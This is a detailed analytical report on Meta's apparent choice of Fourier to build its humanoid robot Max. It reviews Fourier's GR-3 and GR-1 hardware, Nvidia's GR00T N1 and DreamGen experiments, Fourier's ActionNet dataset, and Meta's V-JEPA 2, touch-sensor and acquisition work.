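GR-3 combines sight, hearing and touch in what Fourier calls an interaction system. Software selects which signal the robot responds to at a given moment, so a tap on the head, for example, can interrupt a conversation. Fixed rules produce quick reactions, such as turning towards a sound or blinking at a touch, while a large language model handles conversation, which takes longer.

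It meets some of Meta's four requirements much better than others.

**Recognising voices from five metres.** GR-3 has four microphones, echo cancellation and software that works out where a sound comes from. If two microphones are 10 centimetres apart, a voice from the side reaches one about 0.3 milliseconds before the other, and software can work out the direction from that delay. The equipment suits the task, but Fourier doesn't give its range in metres or advertise that GR-3 can tell people apart by voice, though the robot does recognise faces.

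Fourier's earlier robots are a poor match for reading gestures from three metres. Fourier advertises face recognition and tracking, but the only gestures its launch statement mentions are those the robot makes in response to emotion. Lucia writes that Fourier targets settings where robots need to understand gestures, but this isn't evidence that its robots have been tested on them. The optional depth camera would make it easier to separate a hand from the wall behind it, because it projects a pattern of light and calculates distance from how the pattern shifts on each surface. Meta and Fourier changed the cameras for Max, which may mean that the existing ones were not good enough.

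Keeping eye contact is the best match, since Fourier says GR-3 turns to the person speaking and looks them in the eye. The robot has two small screens for eyes and a neck that can turn at up to 530 degrees a second, many times faster than it needs to follow someone walking past.

Looking down may be harder for GR-3. One of Fourier's manuals lists 30 degrees of head tilt both up and down, while the other lists 30 degrees one way and only 8.5 the opposite way. If 8.5 degrees is the downward limit, GR-3 would have to bend at the waist to face a seated person a metre away, whose eyes would be about 20 degrees below its own. The angle is about 11 degrees for a robot of Max's height, which is one practical argument for a shorter robot in a living room.

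GR-3 can show that it is listening with a "communication light" and an animated face, and its fast response path can react while the language model is still working on an answer. Fourier doesn't mention an expression for uncertainty. Knowing when to show one is the hard part, and would presumably fall to Meta's own models.

Touch is the part of GR-3 that owes most to Fourier's hospital background, but it is not among Meta's four reported requirements. GR-3 was still a good starting point because Fourier's engineers had already built a robot that turns its head toward people and reacts before its answer is ready. However, few of the details on Meta's list were ready-made.

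By the summer of 2026 Fourier was also presenting GR-3 as a robot for the home. At the July show several GR-3s worked as butlers in a mock apartment, receiving guests and delivering objects. According to 金融界's *直击WAIC2026｜傅利叶“猫猫头”机器人家族等多款新品亮相，诠释“机器人如何服务于人”* (2026), a robot could take a vague remark such as "I'm thirsty", work out what the visitor wanted and plan a route to fetch it. Fourier repeated the demonstration in August. A mock apartment furnished by the company is a relatively easy test, and no success rates were published from either event. Still, the demonstrations took place while Max was in development and involved very similar work.

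### A body for other companies' AI

Fourier's stated strategy is to supply robot bodies on which others can run their AI. It calls GR-1 an ideal carrier for general AI and describes GR-2 as "Made for AI". GR-2 works with three software packages that robotics researchers commonly use, including Nvidia's Isaac Lab. Offering this compatibility makes sense only if Fourier expects customers to write their own programs.

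Fourier's July 2026 partnership with GigaAI is an example of this division of work. Fourier agreed to supply the robot, core components, software for installing AI models on it and places to try them out, while GigaAI agreed to supply an "embodied operation brain", as Gasgoo's *Fourier, GigaAI Forge Strategic Partnership* (2026) reports. GigaAI bases this on a world model, which predicts how a scene will change when the robot acts. The arrangement is close to the reported one with Meta, with GigaAI in Meta's place. In August, Li's *Fourier Showcases 'Tech + Ecosystem' at WRC 2026* (2026) described Fourier as offering outside inventors an "interface" to its hardware and supply chain, including through joint research.

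Lucia doesn't spell out this reason for choosing Fourier. A supplier that hoped to sell its own household AI would be an awkward partner for Meta, since it would learn from Meta's engineers and then compete with them. Fourier looks safer, but some risk remains because the butler demonstration ran on Fourier's own mapping and planning software. Fourier would have to replace much of that software with Muse.

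The strategy lets Fourier improve its hardware with the help of partners who pay for their own AI research. A demanding customer also shows it what to fix. GR-3's documents list no hearing range, while Meta specified five metres. A supplier that works towards such a target ends up with better microphones for its own products, if the contract allows it to use them.

The company also has a more pressing need for new money and a way for its investors to cash out. It has raised roughly 1.5 billion yuan in three rounds since 2022. The largest, of nearly 800 million yuan in early 2025, included two investment firms linked to the Shanghai government, according to 凤凰网. Its first backers have waited about a decade for a return, and a person close to the company told the outlet that institutions and original shareholders were counting on a stock-market listing to cash in. Raising more money privately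 has become harder because investors have recently paused deals with robot makers that lack a major technical breakthrough.

Fourier has converted into a joint-stock company, as a listing requires, but has not registered for the supervised preparation that comes before a listing application in China. Two competitors of similar age, Deep Robotics and Leju, had their listing applications accepted on 18 and 19 May 2026, and each hopes to raise about 2.5 billion yuan. Work on Max seems to have begun within a few weeks of those dates, when being able to name a famous customer would have been especially useful to Fourier.

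## Nvidia's experiments on Fourier's GR-1

Nvidia was running its own AI on a Fourier body more than a year before Meta did. The connection became public in March 2024, when Nvidia announced Project GR00T, its foundation-model project for humanoids, and named nine companies for which it was building an AI platform. The nine included Fourier, two other Chinese companies, Unitree and the carmaker XPENG, and several well-known American developers. Being named was no great distinction, since Nvidia had good reason to list as many potential customers as it could.

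Nvidia's later laboratory work is better evidence. Its researchers recorded training data on GR-1 robots and made the GR-1 the main test robot for GR00T N1, a foundation model they released in March 2025.

### From a camera image to a movement

Nvidia's paper *GR00T N1* (2025) describes the model's two parts. The vision-language part holds 1.34 billion of the model's 2.2 billion parameters. It began as a general model trained on internet images and text, so it could recognise an apple before it was trained on any robot data. Ten times a second, it takes an image from the camera in the robot's head and a written instruction, such as to put a red apple in a basket, and turns them into numbers that represent the scene and the task.

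The action part combines those numbers with the current positions of the robot's joints and produces the next 16 movement commands. It starts from random numbers and corrects them in four steps. To train it, the researchers mixed recorded movements with noise:

mixed value = τ × recorded value + (1 − τ) × noise

Here τ runs from 0, which is pure noise, to 1, which is the recording. The network receives the mixed value and must predict the recording minus the noise. Suppose the elbow should be at 40 degrees and the random starting value is −20. The difference is 60, so a perfect network would add 15 at each of the four steps, passing through −5, 10 and 25 on its way to 40. A real network's estimate changes a little at every step, and the network corrects every joint in all 16 commands together.

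The random start is useful because there is usually more than one good way to reach for something. If the hand passes to the left of a bottle in half the recordings and to the right in the other half, a network trained to give one best answer tends to average the two paths and knock the bottle over. A network that starts from noise produces a path on one side or the other.

Robots have different joints, so GR00T N1 has a set of small networks for each type of robot, at the model's input and output, that translate between the robot's joints and a format shared by all the robots. To use the model on a new robot, a developer trains a new set and then adjusts most of the remaining network. Nvidia designed the model from the start to work on different robots, and nothing in the design depends on GR-1.

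### Where the training data came from

Recordings from real humanoids are slow and expensive to make, so Nvidia's researchers combined a small set of them with a much larger amount of other material.

| Training data | Hours |
|---|---|
| Video of people using their hands, filmed from their own viewpoint | 2,517 |
| Real robots other than GR-1 | 3,200 |
| GR-1 in simulation | 1,743 |
| AI-generated video of GR-1 | 827 |
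| Real GR-1, teleoperated | 88 |

For the last row, an operator wore wrist trackers and gloves that measured finger movements. Software converted the operator's hand positions into joint angles for GR-1 at a rate of 20 times a second, while the computer stored the commands and the view from the robot's head.

The simulated data began with a few dozen demonstrations. A program cut each one into pieces, such as reaching for a cup or carrying it to a shelf, and adjusted the pieces to fit new object positions. It then replayed them in a physics simulator and kept only the attempts that worked. This produced 780,000 demonstrations in 11 hours, which would have taken a person about nine months of continuous work. The training run used only some of them.

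Video of people doesn't include joint commands, so the researchers trained another network to compare two frames a short time apart and compress the change between them into a code. The same code can represent "right arm moves left" for a person and for several different robots, so the model can learn from all of them together.

Almost a third of the material shows GR-1, but only about 1% of the material comes from a physical GR-1. Most of the real-robot data came from Agibot, a Fourier competitor that had collected 1,979 hours on a fleet of 100 robots, about 22 times as much as Nvidia recorded on GR-1. Nvidia clearly found GR-1 workable for recording data, but a company choosing a robot by the amount of existing data would have picked Agibot.

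### Thirteen tasks on the real robot

The researchers tested the model on 13 tabletop tasks. Five involved moving familiar and unfamiliar objects from one container to another. In three, the robot put something into a drawer, cabinet or chest and closed it. Three were industrial tasks: packing machine parts, pouring screws and bolts out of a mesh cup, and passing a cylinder from one hand to the other. The other two tasks needed a pair of robots, one of which handed the cup to the other.

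Operators spent between 15 minutes and three hours recording each task, and the researchers then discarded the poor recordings. The paper doesn't give the number of demonstrations, but if each took about 15 seconds, there would be at most 60 in 15 minutes and roughly 700 in three hours. For the limited-data test, the researchers used a tenth of the recordings, or no more than 18 minutes for any task.

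Nvidia compared GR00T N1 with Diffusion Policy, an established method that also produces movements by removing noise but learns only from recordings of the task itself. The comparison therefore measures how much GR00T N1's earlier training helped.

| Tasks | Diffusion Policy, 10% of data | GR00T N1, 10% of data | Diffusion Policy, all data | GR00T N1, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containers (5) | 3.0% | 35.0% | 36.0% | 82.0% |
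| Drawer, cabinet, chest (3) | 14.3% | 62.0% | 38.6% | 70.9% |
| Industrial (3) | 6.7% | 31.0% | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| Two robots (2) | 27.5% | 50.0% | 62.5% | 82.5% |
| Average of all 13 | 10.2% | 42.6% | 46.4% | 76.8% |

GR00T N1 did nearly as well with a tenth of the recordings as Diffusion Policy did with all of them. The percentages slightly overstate how often both methods completed the tasks, because the researchers gave partial credit, for example when the robot grasped an object but failed to place it. Most results also come from only ten attempts, so the figures for single tasks are less reliable than the averages. GR00T N1 scored 87% on the cabinet with a tenth of the data and 70% with all of it, but the additional recordings probably didn't make it that much worse.

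Extra training could also do harm by removing skills the model already had. The researchers placed an apple to the left of the robot's hands and told the robot to put it in the basket. Before training on the specific tasks, the model picked up the apple with the left hand, passed it to the right and put it in the basket, though jerkily. After that training it failed, because all the new recordings used only the right hand. A household robot that learns to load one family's dishwasher could lose other skills in the same way.

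The experiment's main weakness as evidence about Fourier is that it compared two AI methods, both on GR-1, and a better or worse robot would have changed the scores of both. The tests establish that GR-1's arms and hands were good enough for a capable model to succeed about three-quarters of the time, and that they survived a lot of use. The protocol implies around 700 scored attempts, on top of the 88 hours of recording. In the paper's acknowledgements, Nvidia thanks Gu Jie and five of his colleagues for hardware support and maintenance of the robots. This is probably the detail most relevant to Meta, since it means Fourier had already looked after an American AI laboratory's robots, with its founder involved.

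The tests covered only part of what Max has to do. According to the paper, the model mainly handles short tabletop tasks. The paper leaves walking while handling objects to future work, which it predicts will require better humanoid hardware as well as better models. The tests did not involve conversation or eye contact.

In its summary of the research, Nvidia says GR00T N1 performed household tasks on both GR-1 and humanoids made by 1X, another company on the 2024 list. Lucia mentions only GR-1, which makes Fourier's role sound more exclusive than it was.

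### Teaching GR-1 from generated video

Even with a foundation model, each new skill still needed an operator to demonstrate it. Two months later, Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, tried to replace most of those demonstrations with video that an AI model had made up. Most of them worked at Nvidia, and their method has four steps:

1. They took a video generator trained on internet video and trained it further on 2,884 recordings of GR-1 picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. From these it learned what the robot looks like and how its arms can move.
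2. They gave it a photograph of a scene and an instruction, such as to water the flowers. It generated a video of GR-1 doing so, although it had never seen GR-1 pour anything.
3. A second network looked at pairs of frames and estimated which joint commands would have moved the robot from one to the next. It had learned to do this from the original recordings, where the commands were known.
4. They trained GR00T N1 on the generated videos and the estimated commands, then ran it on the real robot.

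Nvidia used 50 generated videos and no human demonstrations for each of 14 new behaviours. The average score rose from 11.2%, for a model trained only on the pick-and-place recordings, to 43.2%. Results varied widely between behaviours.

| New behaviour | Before | After | What earned full marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a keyboard | 0% | 90% | Pressing it |
| Water flowers | 50% | 95% | Pouring from the bottle |
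| Use a vacuum cleaner | 0% | 55% | Making a sweeping motion |
| Iron a shirt | 0% | 20% | Pressing the iron on the shirt |
| Light a candle | 10% | 15% | Bringing the lighter to the candle |
| Close a lunchbox | 0% | 10% | Closing it |

The scoring was generous and did not require a candle to burn or a crease to disappear. Picking up the right object usually earned half marks, so a model that had never poured anything could score 50% at watering flowers. The gain is still real, because the same scoring applied to both models.

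In rooms where nobody had recorded the robot, the average success rate over 13 tasks rose from zero to 28.5%. The researchers only had to photograph each new room. This matters for a home robot because a company can't send operators to record demonstrations in every customer's kitchen.

Another Nvidia experiment shows more clearly how much generated video helps. On hammering, wiping, folding and stacking, GR00T N1 averaged 37% after training on 10 real demonstrations of each task (25 for folding). Adding 300 generated videos per task raised this to 46.4%. With the full set of 100 real demonstrations and no generated video, it reached 69%. Each real demonstration helped far more than each generated video, so a company that wanted a capable robot needed physical robots to record demonstrations on. That is a reason for Meta to want its own prototypes before it has anything to sell.

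The method also improved results on two robot arms from other makers, so it did not rely on anything specific to Fourier's robot. Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their tasks were fairly simple and used only a few of the movements GR-1 can make. Generating one large set of videos, for a simulated kitchen, took 1,500 graphics processors 54 hours, which Meta could manage more easily than almost any other company.

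### ActionNet, Fourier's own recordings

Fourier was collecting data at the same time. Qiao (2025) reported in *Chinese Robotics Pioneer Fourier Makes Humanoid Dataset Open Source* that the company released ActionNet in March 2025, together with software for recording data and for training and running a model. Fourier made the dataset with a researcher from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. It contains more than 30,000 teleoperated recordings, or about 140 hours, which is more than one and a half times as much as Nvidia collected on the real GR-1.

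On its project page, Fourier lists two versions of GR-1 and the later GR-2, with both six-movement and twelve-movement hands. An operator wearing an Apple Vision Pro headset saw through the robot's camera and controlled its arms and fingers by moving their own. Most recordings last about 15 seconds and show two-handed work at a table, including pouring, inserting parts, opening cabinets and placing objects precisely. The objects include cups, food, clamps and measuring tapes.

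Each recording also needs a written description so a model can learn to connect instructions with movements. Fourier gave 26 frames from each video to a vision-language model, which wrote the instruction a person might have given, and people then checked the results. The descriptions average 53 words, far longer than what a person would usually say to a robot at home, so a developer would probably have to shorten them before training a household assistant.

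Fourier trained three standard learning methods on the data and calls their performance on its robots "impressive", but gives no success rates. Two outside papers, *GR-Dexter Technical Report* (2025) and *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026), cite the dataset, though a citation doesn't mean that anyone trained a model on it.

ActionNet would have been of limited direct use to Meta. Its licence allows research but not commercial use, so Meta could not have used it for a consumer product unless Fourier agreed to other terms. Max also appears to have new hands, and finger commands recorded for one hand work poorly on another. Fourier's experience of making the dataset would have been more useful. After 30,000 recordings, its engineers should know which fingers break first, how much delay an operator can tolerate and where the head camera has to sit to keep the hands in view. They had also written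 the teleoperation software, which Meta could have used to start recording soon after Max first stood up.

### Nvidia moves on to other robots

Nvidia's results on GR-1 are old by the standards of late 2026. The last major improvement it reported on the real robot came in June 2025, with *GR00T N1.5* (2025). The researchers put two fruits on a table and asked the robot to put one of them on a plate. The new model went for the correct fruit 93.3% of the time, up from 46.6% for the old model, which was close to chance. The overall success rate rose from 43.3% to 83.0%. On 12 of the behaviours taught from generated video, the new model scored 38.3%, compared with 13.1% for the old one.

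The researchers then moved the model to G1, a humanoid made by Fourier's competitor Unitree. After training on 1,000 recordings from that robot, it succeeded 98.8% of the time on a similar fruit test. We can't use the success rates to compare the two robots, because the model had extra training on G1. The model had also already seen the toy fruits in the GR-1 recordings, so some of what it learned on GR-1 may have helped it on G1.

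After that, GR-1 mostly disappeared from the published tests. Nvidia's *GR00T N1.6* (December 2025) covers experiments on Unitree's G1, Agibot's Genie-1 and a pair of YAM robot arms. Nvidia tested N1.7, released in April 2026, on the same three, and GR-1 appears in that release mainly as a setting in a sample command. In June 2026 Nvidia chose Unitree's H2 Plus for its reference humanoid. It has not explained why it changed robots.

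N1.7 also learned from 20,854 hours of human video, about eight times as much as the first version. Nvidia introduced GR00T 2 on 9 November in *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026). According to *英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business and technology site Huxiu, GR00T 2 trained on about 403,000 hours of human video and 23,500 hours of robot teleoperation. It predicts how the scene will change as well as how the robot should move. On 50 tasks that the test robot had never performed, it succeeded 40% of the time with no demonstrations and 95% with five per task, which took less than three minutes to record. In 2025, GR00T N1 averaged 77% with up to three hours of recording per task, though on different tasks and with partial credit.

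When a model can learn a task on an unfamiliar robot from five demonstrations, it matters much less which company's robot earlier researchers used. GR00T 2 came too late to affect Meta's choice, but the trend was already visible in spring 2026, when Meta was probably choosing a partner or had just chosen one.

The timing casts some doubt on Lucia's claim that the link to Nvidia "also helped". In May 2025 Nvidia named Fourier among the developers adopting its robotics software. In March 2026 its list of humanoid companies building on its technology included Agibot, Figure and 1X, but not Fourier. Fourier may well have kept using Nvidia's tools, and Max has an Nvidia computer. But anyone at Meta who consulted Nvidia's latest publications for advice on which Chinese humanoid to use would have found Unitree and Agibot. Fourier's record with Nvidia could have reassured Meta that an American AI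 team could work with the company and its robots. But to prefer Fourier on this basis, Meta would have had to give Nvidia's 2025 experiments more weight than its newer ones, and there is no report that Meta considered either.

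## Meta's own AI and robotics work

Meta's humanoid programme began in February 2025, more than a year before Max, when Andrew Bosworth announced a robotics group in an internal memo. The group was part of Reality Labs, the division that makes Meta's headsets and smart glasses. It would develop consumer humanoids "with a goal of maximizing Llama's platform capabilities", according to Reuters' *Meta plans investments into AI-driven humanoid robots, memo shows* (2025). Llama was Meta's main family of AI models at the time. Reality Labs had lost about $5 billion in the previous quarter and had long spent heavily on products that might take years to pay off.

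Meta hired Marc Whitten to run the group. He had just left Cruise, General Motors' self-driving company, and had earlier worked at Unity, Amazon and Microsoft, where he was a founding engineer on the Xbox team, GeekWire reported. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that he could hire about 100 engineers in the first year, according to the business site Verdict. Whitten still led the group in September 2025. The 2026 reports about Max name only Bosworth and Li-Chen Miller, so it is unclear who leads it now.

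### A plan modelled on Android

Bloomberg reported at the time that Meta would build its own humanoid hardware, at first for household chores, and develop AI, sensors and software for robots that other companies made and sold. Reuters reported that Meta had opened talks with robot makers, including Unitree and Figure, and had no immediate plan to sell a Meta-branded robot.

Meta wanted to play the role in robots that Google plays in phones with Android, according to Verdict. Google writes the operating system, and dozens of manufacturers build phones around it. In the memo, Bosworth listed technologies Meta already had for this, including hand tracking and always-on sensors. Hand tracking lets a headset locate each finger from camera images. The same software could read a person's gestures for a robot, or turn film of human hands into training data. Always-on sensors let glasses listen all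 day on a tiny battery, and a household robot also has to notice when someone speaks to it.

The comparison with phones has a weakness. Most phones have a touchscreen, a camera and a speaker, so one program runs on all of them with small changes, but two robots with different arms need different joint commands to pick up the same cup. Bosworth's answer is that any company could use Meta's software "as long as your robot meets these specs". Meta can hardly set those specifications without trying them on a real machine. Google faced a similar problem and had HTC, Samsung and others build its Nexus phones, partly to show manufacturers what Android could do. Max may have the same purpose, though nobody at Meta has described it that way.

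If so, Fourier is a natural partner, because it already sells robot bodies for other companies' AI and could become an early licensee. Meta would also compete with Nvidia, which offers robot makers its GR00T models and made the computer inside Max.

### Bosworth's case for software

*Humanoid robots are Meta's next 'AR-size bet'* (Heath, 2025), which The Verge also ran, reports an interview in which Bosworth defended this plan. "AR" is augmented reality, on which Meta has spent billions. Bosworth mainly argued that hardware is hard but software is the bottleneck.

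He demonstrated it by picking up Heath's glass of water. Robots can run and do flips, he said, because the ground is very stable, but a robot that tried to lift the glass would probably crush it or spill the water. The physics supports him. To hold a glass between a thumb and a finger, each has to press with a force of at least:

squeeze = weight ÷ (2 × friction coefficient)

A half-kilogram glass weighs about 5 newtons. To hold it dry, with a friction coefficient of 0.5, the robot must squeeze with about 5 newtons of force. If the glass is wet and the coefficient falls to 0.2, the force must rise to about 12 newtons. A camera can't reliably see the difference, so the robot needs the touch reflex that tightens a slipping grip.

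Bosworth said this "sensor loop" did not yet exist for a task such as gently taking keys out of a jeans pocket, and Meta would have to build the dataset for it. Heath reports that the robotics group was working with Meta's Superintelligence lab on a world model that could simulate a dexterous hand. Bosworth also doubted that Tesla could repeat its self-driving strategy with its Optimus humanoid. Tesla's customers produce driving data by using their cars, but he could not see where equivalent data for robots would come from.

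Bosworth's argument that software is the bottleneck is better evidence of Meta's thinking than anything in Lucia's article, because he made it on the record, months before Max. He told Heath, "I don't care about us being the hardware manufacturers." A company with that view has good reason to get the body from someone else and put its own people on the AI.

Still, Bosworth draws the line between hardware and software too sharply. A hand that can feel a glass slipping needs hardware such as fingertip sensors and motors that respond quickly. He played down the need for elaborate hands, saying that 23 degrees of freedom were unnecessary and that he would be happy with two thumbs. Max nevertheless has five-fingered hands, and the companies chose to improve them for Max 2.

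### The hardware engineers Meta already had

At the time of the interview, Meta was building its own humanoid, which employees called Metabot. The project's outcome is not public. Max may be its successor or a separate project.

Meta also had people who knew how to design a robot's body. Bosworth singled out Sangbae Kim, whom Meta had hired from MIT. Kim is known for the Cheetah, a four-legged running robot whose large motors drive the legs through gear ratios of around 6 to 1. These gears multiply the rotor's inertia by only 36, compared with 10,000 for a 100-to-1 reducer, so the legs yield easily when something hits them. Kim therefore brought much of the same expertise in gentle joints that Lucia credits to Fourier's hospital years.

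The other hires Bosworth named came from inside Meta. Jinsong Yu had designed the software for Orion, a prototype of augmented-reality glasses, and Ning Li, who had been at Meta for 15 years, led the engineering team. Meta also hired Jian Zhang, Apple's lead AI researcher for robotics, into a unit called Meta Robotics Studio, Gurman reports in *Apple's lead AI researcher for robotics heads to Meta*. Ashish Kumar, who led AI for Tesla's Optimus, moved to Meta in September 2025. Tesla North's *Tesla Optimus AI Lead Departs for Meta* (2025) quotes him as saying that he would have earned much more by staying.

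Chen Jing's remark that hardware manufacturing is a weakness of Meta's needs some qualification, because Meta had engineers who could design a joint. It probably lacked a complete body that already worked, a factory that could change one within days, and nearby suppliers. Metabot complicates this explanation, because Meta had been working on a body for months and still went to Shanghai. Metabot may have been going slowly, or Meta may have wanted a second design to compare with it, and either would fit what is known.

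### How V-JEPA 2 learns from video

Meta's most detailed public work on robot AI before Max is V-JEPA 2, a model trained mostly on video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) describe how they built it at FAIR, Meta's long-established research laboratory.

They started with more than a million hours of internet video, including 134,000 hours of tutorials. During training, a program hides patches of each clip, and the model has to predict what is in them. It does not try to redraw the missing picture. An encoder, a network with about a billion parameters, turns the video into lists of numbers that represent its content, and a second network, the predictor, estimates the numbers for the hidden parts:

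error = | prediction from the visible parts − encoding of the hidden parts |

Predicting numbers instead of pixels lets the model ignore details that nobody could predict. The paper's example is the position of each blade of grass in a field. When someone pours tea, the tilt of the pot determines what happens next, while the exact shape of the steam doesn't matter. A model that predicted every pixel would use much of its capacity on the steam.

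With this method, if the encoder gave every video the same numbers, the predictor would always be right and the model would learn nothing. To prevent this, the researchers took the encodings of the hidden parts from a copy of the encoder. The copy's weights are a slow moving average of the original's, and training never adjusts them directly to reduce the error.

At this stage the model had learned something about how scenes change but nothing about how a robot's movements affect them. The researchers froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, with 300 million parameters, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The recordings came from Droid, a public dataset in which people steered a Franka robot arm remotely. Seven numbers describe the gripper's state at each moment: three for position, three for orientation and one for how far it is open. An action is the change in those numbers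 over a quarter of a second. The predictor's task was to estimate the encoding of the next picture from the current picture and an action.

The model was also trained to predict two steps ahead from its own first prediction, because small errors grow when a model builds on its own output. The recordings included failures and had no labels for the task or for success. This is not a problem, because a model of this kind can learn as much about the world from a dropped cup as from one the robot held.

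### Planning towards a photograph

To give the robot a task, a person shows the model a photograph of the desired result, such as a cup on a plate. The model encodes the photograph and the current camera image. It then uses its predictor to estimate the outcomes of possible movements and measures how far each outcome is from the goal.

Suppose an encoding had only three numbers and the goal was (5, 2, 1). Moving left would lead to (4, 2, 2), which is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 away from the goal. Moving right would lead to (1, 3, 1), which is 4 + 1 + 0 = 5 away, so the robot moves left. V-JEPA 2 encodes each picture as about 360,000 numbers, but the comparison works the same way.

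The model can't test every possible movement, so it tests a random sample. According to JEPA Wiki, an online reference on this family of models, it tests 800 candidates in each of ten rounds and centres each new round on the best candidates from the last. That makes 8,000 simulated attempts for one action. The robot carries out the action, which can move the gripper by at most about 13 centimetres, then takes a new picture and plans again.

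Assran and colleagues tested the model on Franka arms in two laboratories that do not appear in the Droid data. They collected no recordings in either place. Each arm had a two-finger gripper, and the model saw the scene through a single cheap camera. In the simplest test, the gripper had to reach a point shown in a photograph, and it came within 4 centimetres every time. The tests with objects were harder. JEPA Wiki lists these results, from ten attempts per task in each laboratory:

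| Task | First laboratory | Second laboratory | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 70% | 60% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 30% | 20% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 90% | 60% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 80% | 50% | 65% |

The model did better at picking up and placing a box than at just grasping one, which is odd because placing a box requires grasping it first. With only 20 attempts per task, chance may explain part of the gap.

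The researchers ran two other models on the same arms. Octo, trained on over a million robot recordings and then on Droid, grasped the cup in one of ten attempts in the second laboratory. Cosmos, an Nvidia model that plans by generating video, never grasped it. V-JEPA 2's advantage over both is large enough to be convincing despite the small samples.

Meta's *INTRODUCING V-JEPA 2* presents the small amount of robot data as the method's main attraction. Nvidia's GR00T N1 needed up to three hours of recordings for each task on Fourier's GR-1, while V-JEPA 2 needed none in the new laboratories. Not needing recordings from each new place would greatly help a robot that has to work in millions of different kitchens.

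But the model was slow. It took about 16 seconds to plan each action, and the pick-and-place test allowed 18 actions, so moving one cup could take nearly five minutes. Planning the same number of actions with Cosmos would have taken more than an hour.

A humanoid would also make the planning problem much bigger. An action for the Franka arm has seven numbers. Two arms with GR-3's optional hands would need about 36, because each hand needs six for its position and angle and 12 for its finger joints. If a planner tried three values for each number, seven numbers would give about 2,200 combinations and 36 would give about 150 quadrillion. Sampling avoids checking them all, but good movements become much harder to find by chance. The camera also stood still in the tests, whereas a humanoid's camera is in its head, so every step changes the whole picture.

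Someone also has to supply the photograph, and a person who asks a robot to tidy the living room doesn't usually have a picture of the tidied room.

### Version 2.1

Meta's researchers improved V-JEPA 2 in March 2026. The model had often failed to grasp objects because it misjudged depth, according to TechTalks' *Why Meta’s V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026). The old training method scored the model only on the hidden parts of the video, so it did not push the model to keep precise information about where visible objects were. The new method also scores the model on the visible parts, trains it at several layers of the network instead of only the last, and processes still images and video separately before combining them, according to JEPA Wiki's *V-JEPA 2.1* page. The researchers also used more data and larger models.

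How much this helped is not entirely clear. TechTalks reports a 20 percent improvement in grasping, while one copy of the *V-JEPA 2.1* abstract gives 20 percentage points. V-JEPA 2 averaged 45% over the cup and the box, so a 20 percent improvement would bring the rate to 54%, and 20 points would bring it to 65%. Even at 65%, the robot would fail about one grasp in three.

The new model also suits a robot because it comes in compressed versions with 300 million and 80 million parameters. At two bytes per parameter, the smallest takes up 160 megabytes, a tiny part of the memory in a Jetson Thor.

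None of the reports about Max mention V-JEPA. V-JEPA's published tests used arms that Meta bought, which were bolted to tables and had two-finger grippers. If Meta wanted to find out whether its methods work on a walking robot with hands, it needed a humanoid, and Fourier could supply one sooner than almost any other company.

Meta's *Reimagining Independence*, published in July 2026, describes how the University of Pittsburgh uses the company's AI models in robots that assist people with disabilities. This is a small-scale version of the Android plan, in which Meta provides the software and someone else provides the machine.

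### Touch

In October 2024, Meta presented Digit 360, a touch sensor shaped like a human fingertip. A tiny camera inside records how a soft surface deforms, viewed from behind, and software uses the images to work out where and how hard something is pressing. A sensor like this could detect when a wet glass starts to slip.

Meta again outsourced production, arranging for GelSight, an American maker of touch sensors, to make Digit 360. There is no report that Max uses the sensor, but the improved hands planned for Max 2 would be an obvious place to try it.

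### The purchase of Assured Robot Intelligence

On 1 May 2026 Meta announced that it had bought Assured Robot Intelligence (ARI), a roughly year-old San Diego start-up with about 20 employees. *Meta buys a humanoid brain* (Mossalgue, 2026) reports that the price is undisclosed and that ARI was developing foundation models to control a humanoid's whole body during household tasks. A Meta spokesperson told Business Insider that ARI's technology helps robots "understand, predict, and adapt to human behaviors".

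V-JEPA 2 leaves out whole-body control, the coordination of a robot's arms and legs. A person who reaches for a high shelf rises onto their toes, leans and puts out the other arm for balance, all in one movement. If separate programs run a robot's arms and legs, the arms may reach too far for the legs to keep the robot balanced.

ARI's founders are Xiaolong Wang, a former Nvidia researcher, and Lerrel Pinto, a professor at New York University. Both had published on problems that Max raises. Wang co-wrote *Expressive Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots* (2024), which describes training a Unitree humanoid in simulation to copy human movements with its upper body. The legs only had to keep the robot upright and moving at the right speed, which made the problem much easier. Pinto co-wrote *On Bringing Robots Home* (2023), in which people recorded chores with an iPhone fixed to a cheap grabbing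 stick, and a wheeled robot then learned new tasks in about 20 minutes each. The robot succeeded 81% of the time on 109 tasks in 10 homes.

Another of Wang's papers, *Open-TeleVision* (2024), describes a system that lets an operator with a virtual-reality headset see from a humanoid's viewpoint and move its arms. Wang and his co-authors tested it on Unitree's H1 and Fourier's GR-1. Meta bought ARI only weeks before work on Max seems to have begun, and so acquired a researcher whose laboratory had already worked with a Fourier humanoid.

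Lucia doesn't mention this link. It is closer to Meta than Fourier's place on an Nvidia list, but it is still a weak explanation. The same laboratory knew Unitree's robot equally well, Meta may have chosen Fourier before the purchase, and there is no report that anyone asked Wang for advice.

Wang's training plans fit well with Meta's smart glasses, whose cameras record roughly what wearers see, including their own hands. Chowdhry's *Assured Robot Intelligence Joins Meta* quotes him predicting that progress would come from "learning directly from human experience, not teleoperation alone". If 10,000 volunteers each recorded an hour of housework a day with the glasses, they would produce 400,000 hours in 40 days, about as much human video as Nvidia used for GR00T 2. That would be one answer to Bosworth's question about where robot data comes from, though the volunteers' families and visitors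 would also have to agree to being recorded.

ARI's team joined Meta Superintelligence Labs, the AI division that Alexandr Wang, the former head of the data company Scale AI, was leading in 2025. The division has access to most of Meta's computing power, on which the company planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion in 2026. The robotics group that Bosworth set up belongs to Reality Labs. Meta's most prominent work on AI for robots is therefore in one division and its work on robot bodies in another, which makes it easier to have an outside company build the body.

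### What a body would add to Muse

By the time Meta built Max, Muse had replaced Llama in the plan. As a consumer agent, Muse can carry out a task in several steps, such as comparing prices and then placing an order, whereas a simple chatbot only answers. It does all of this on a screen or through other software.

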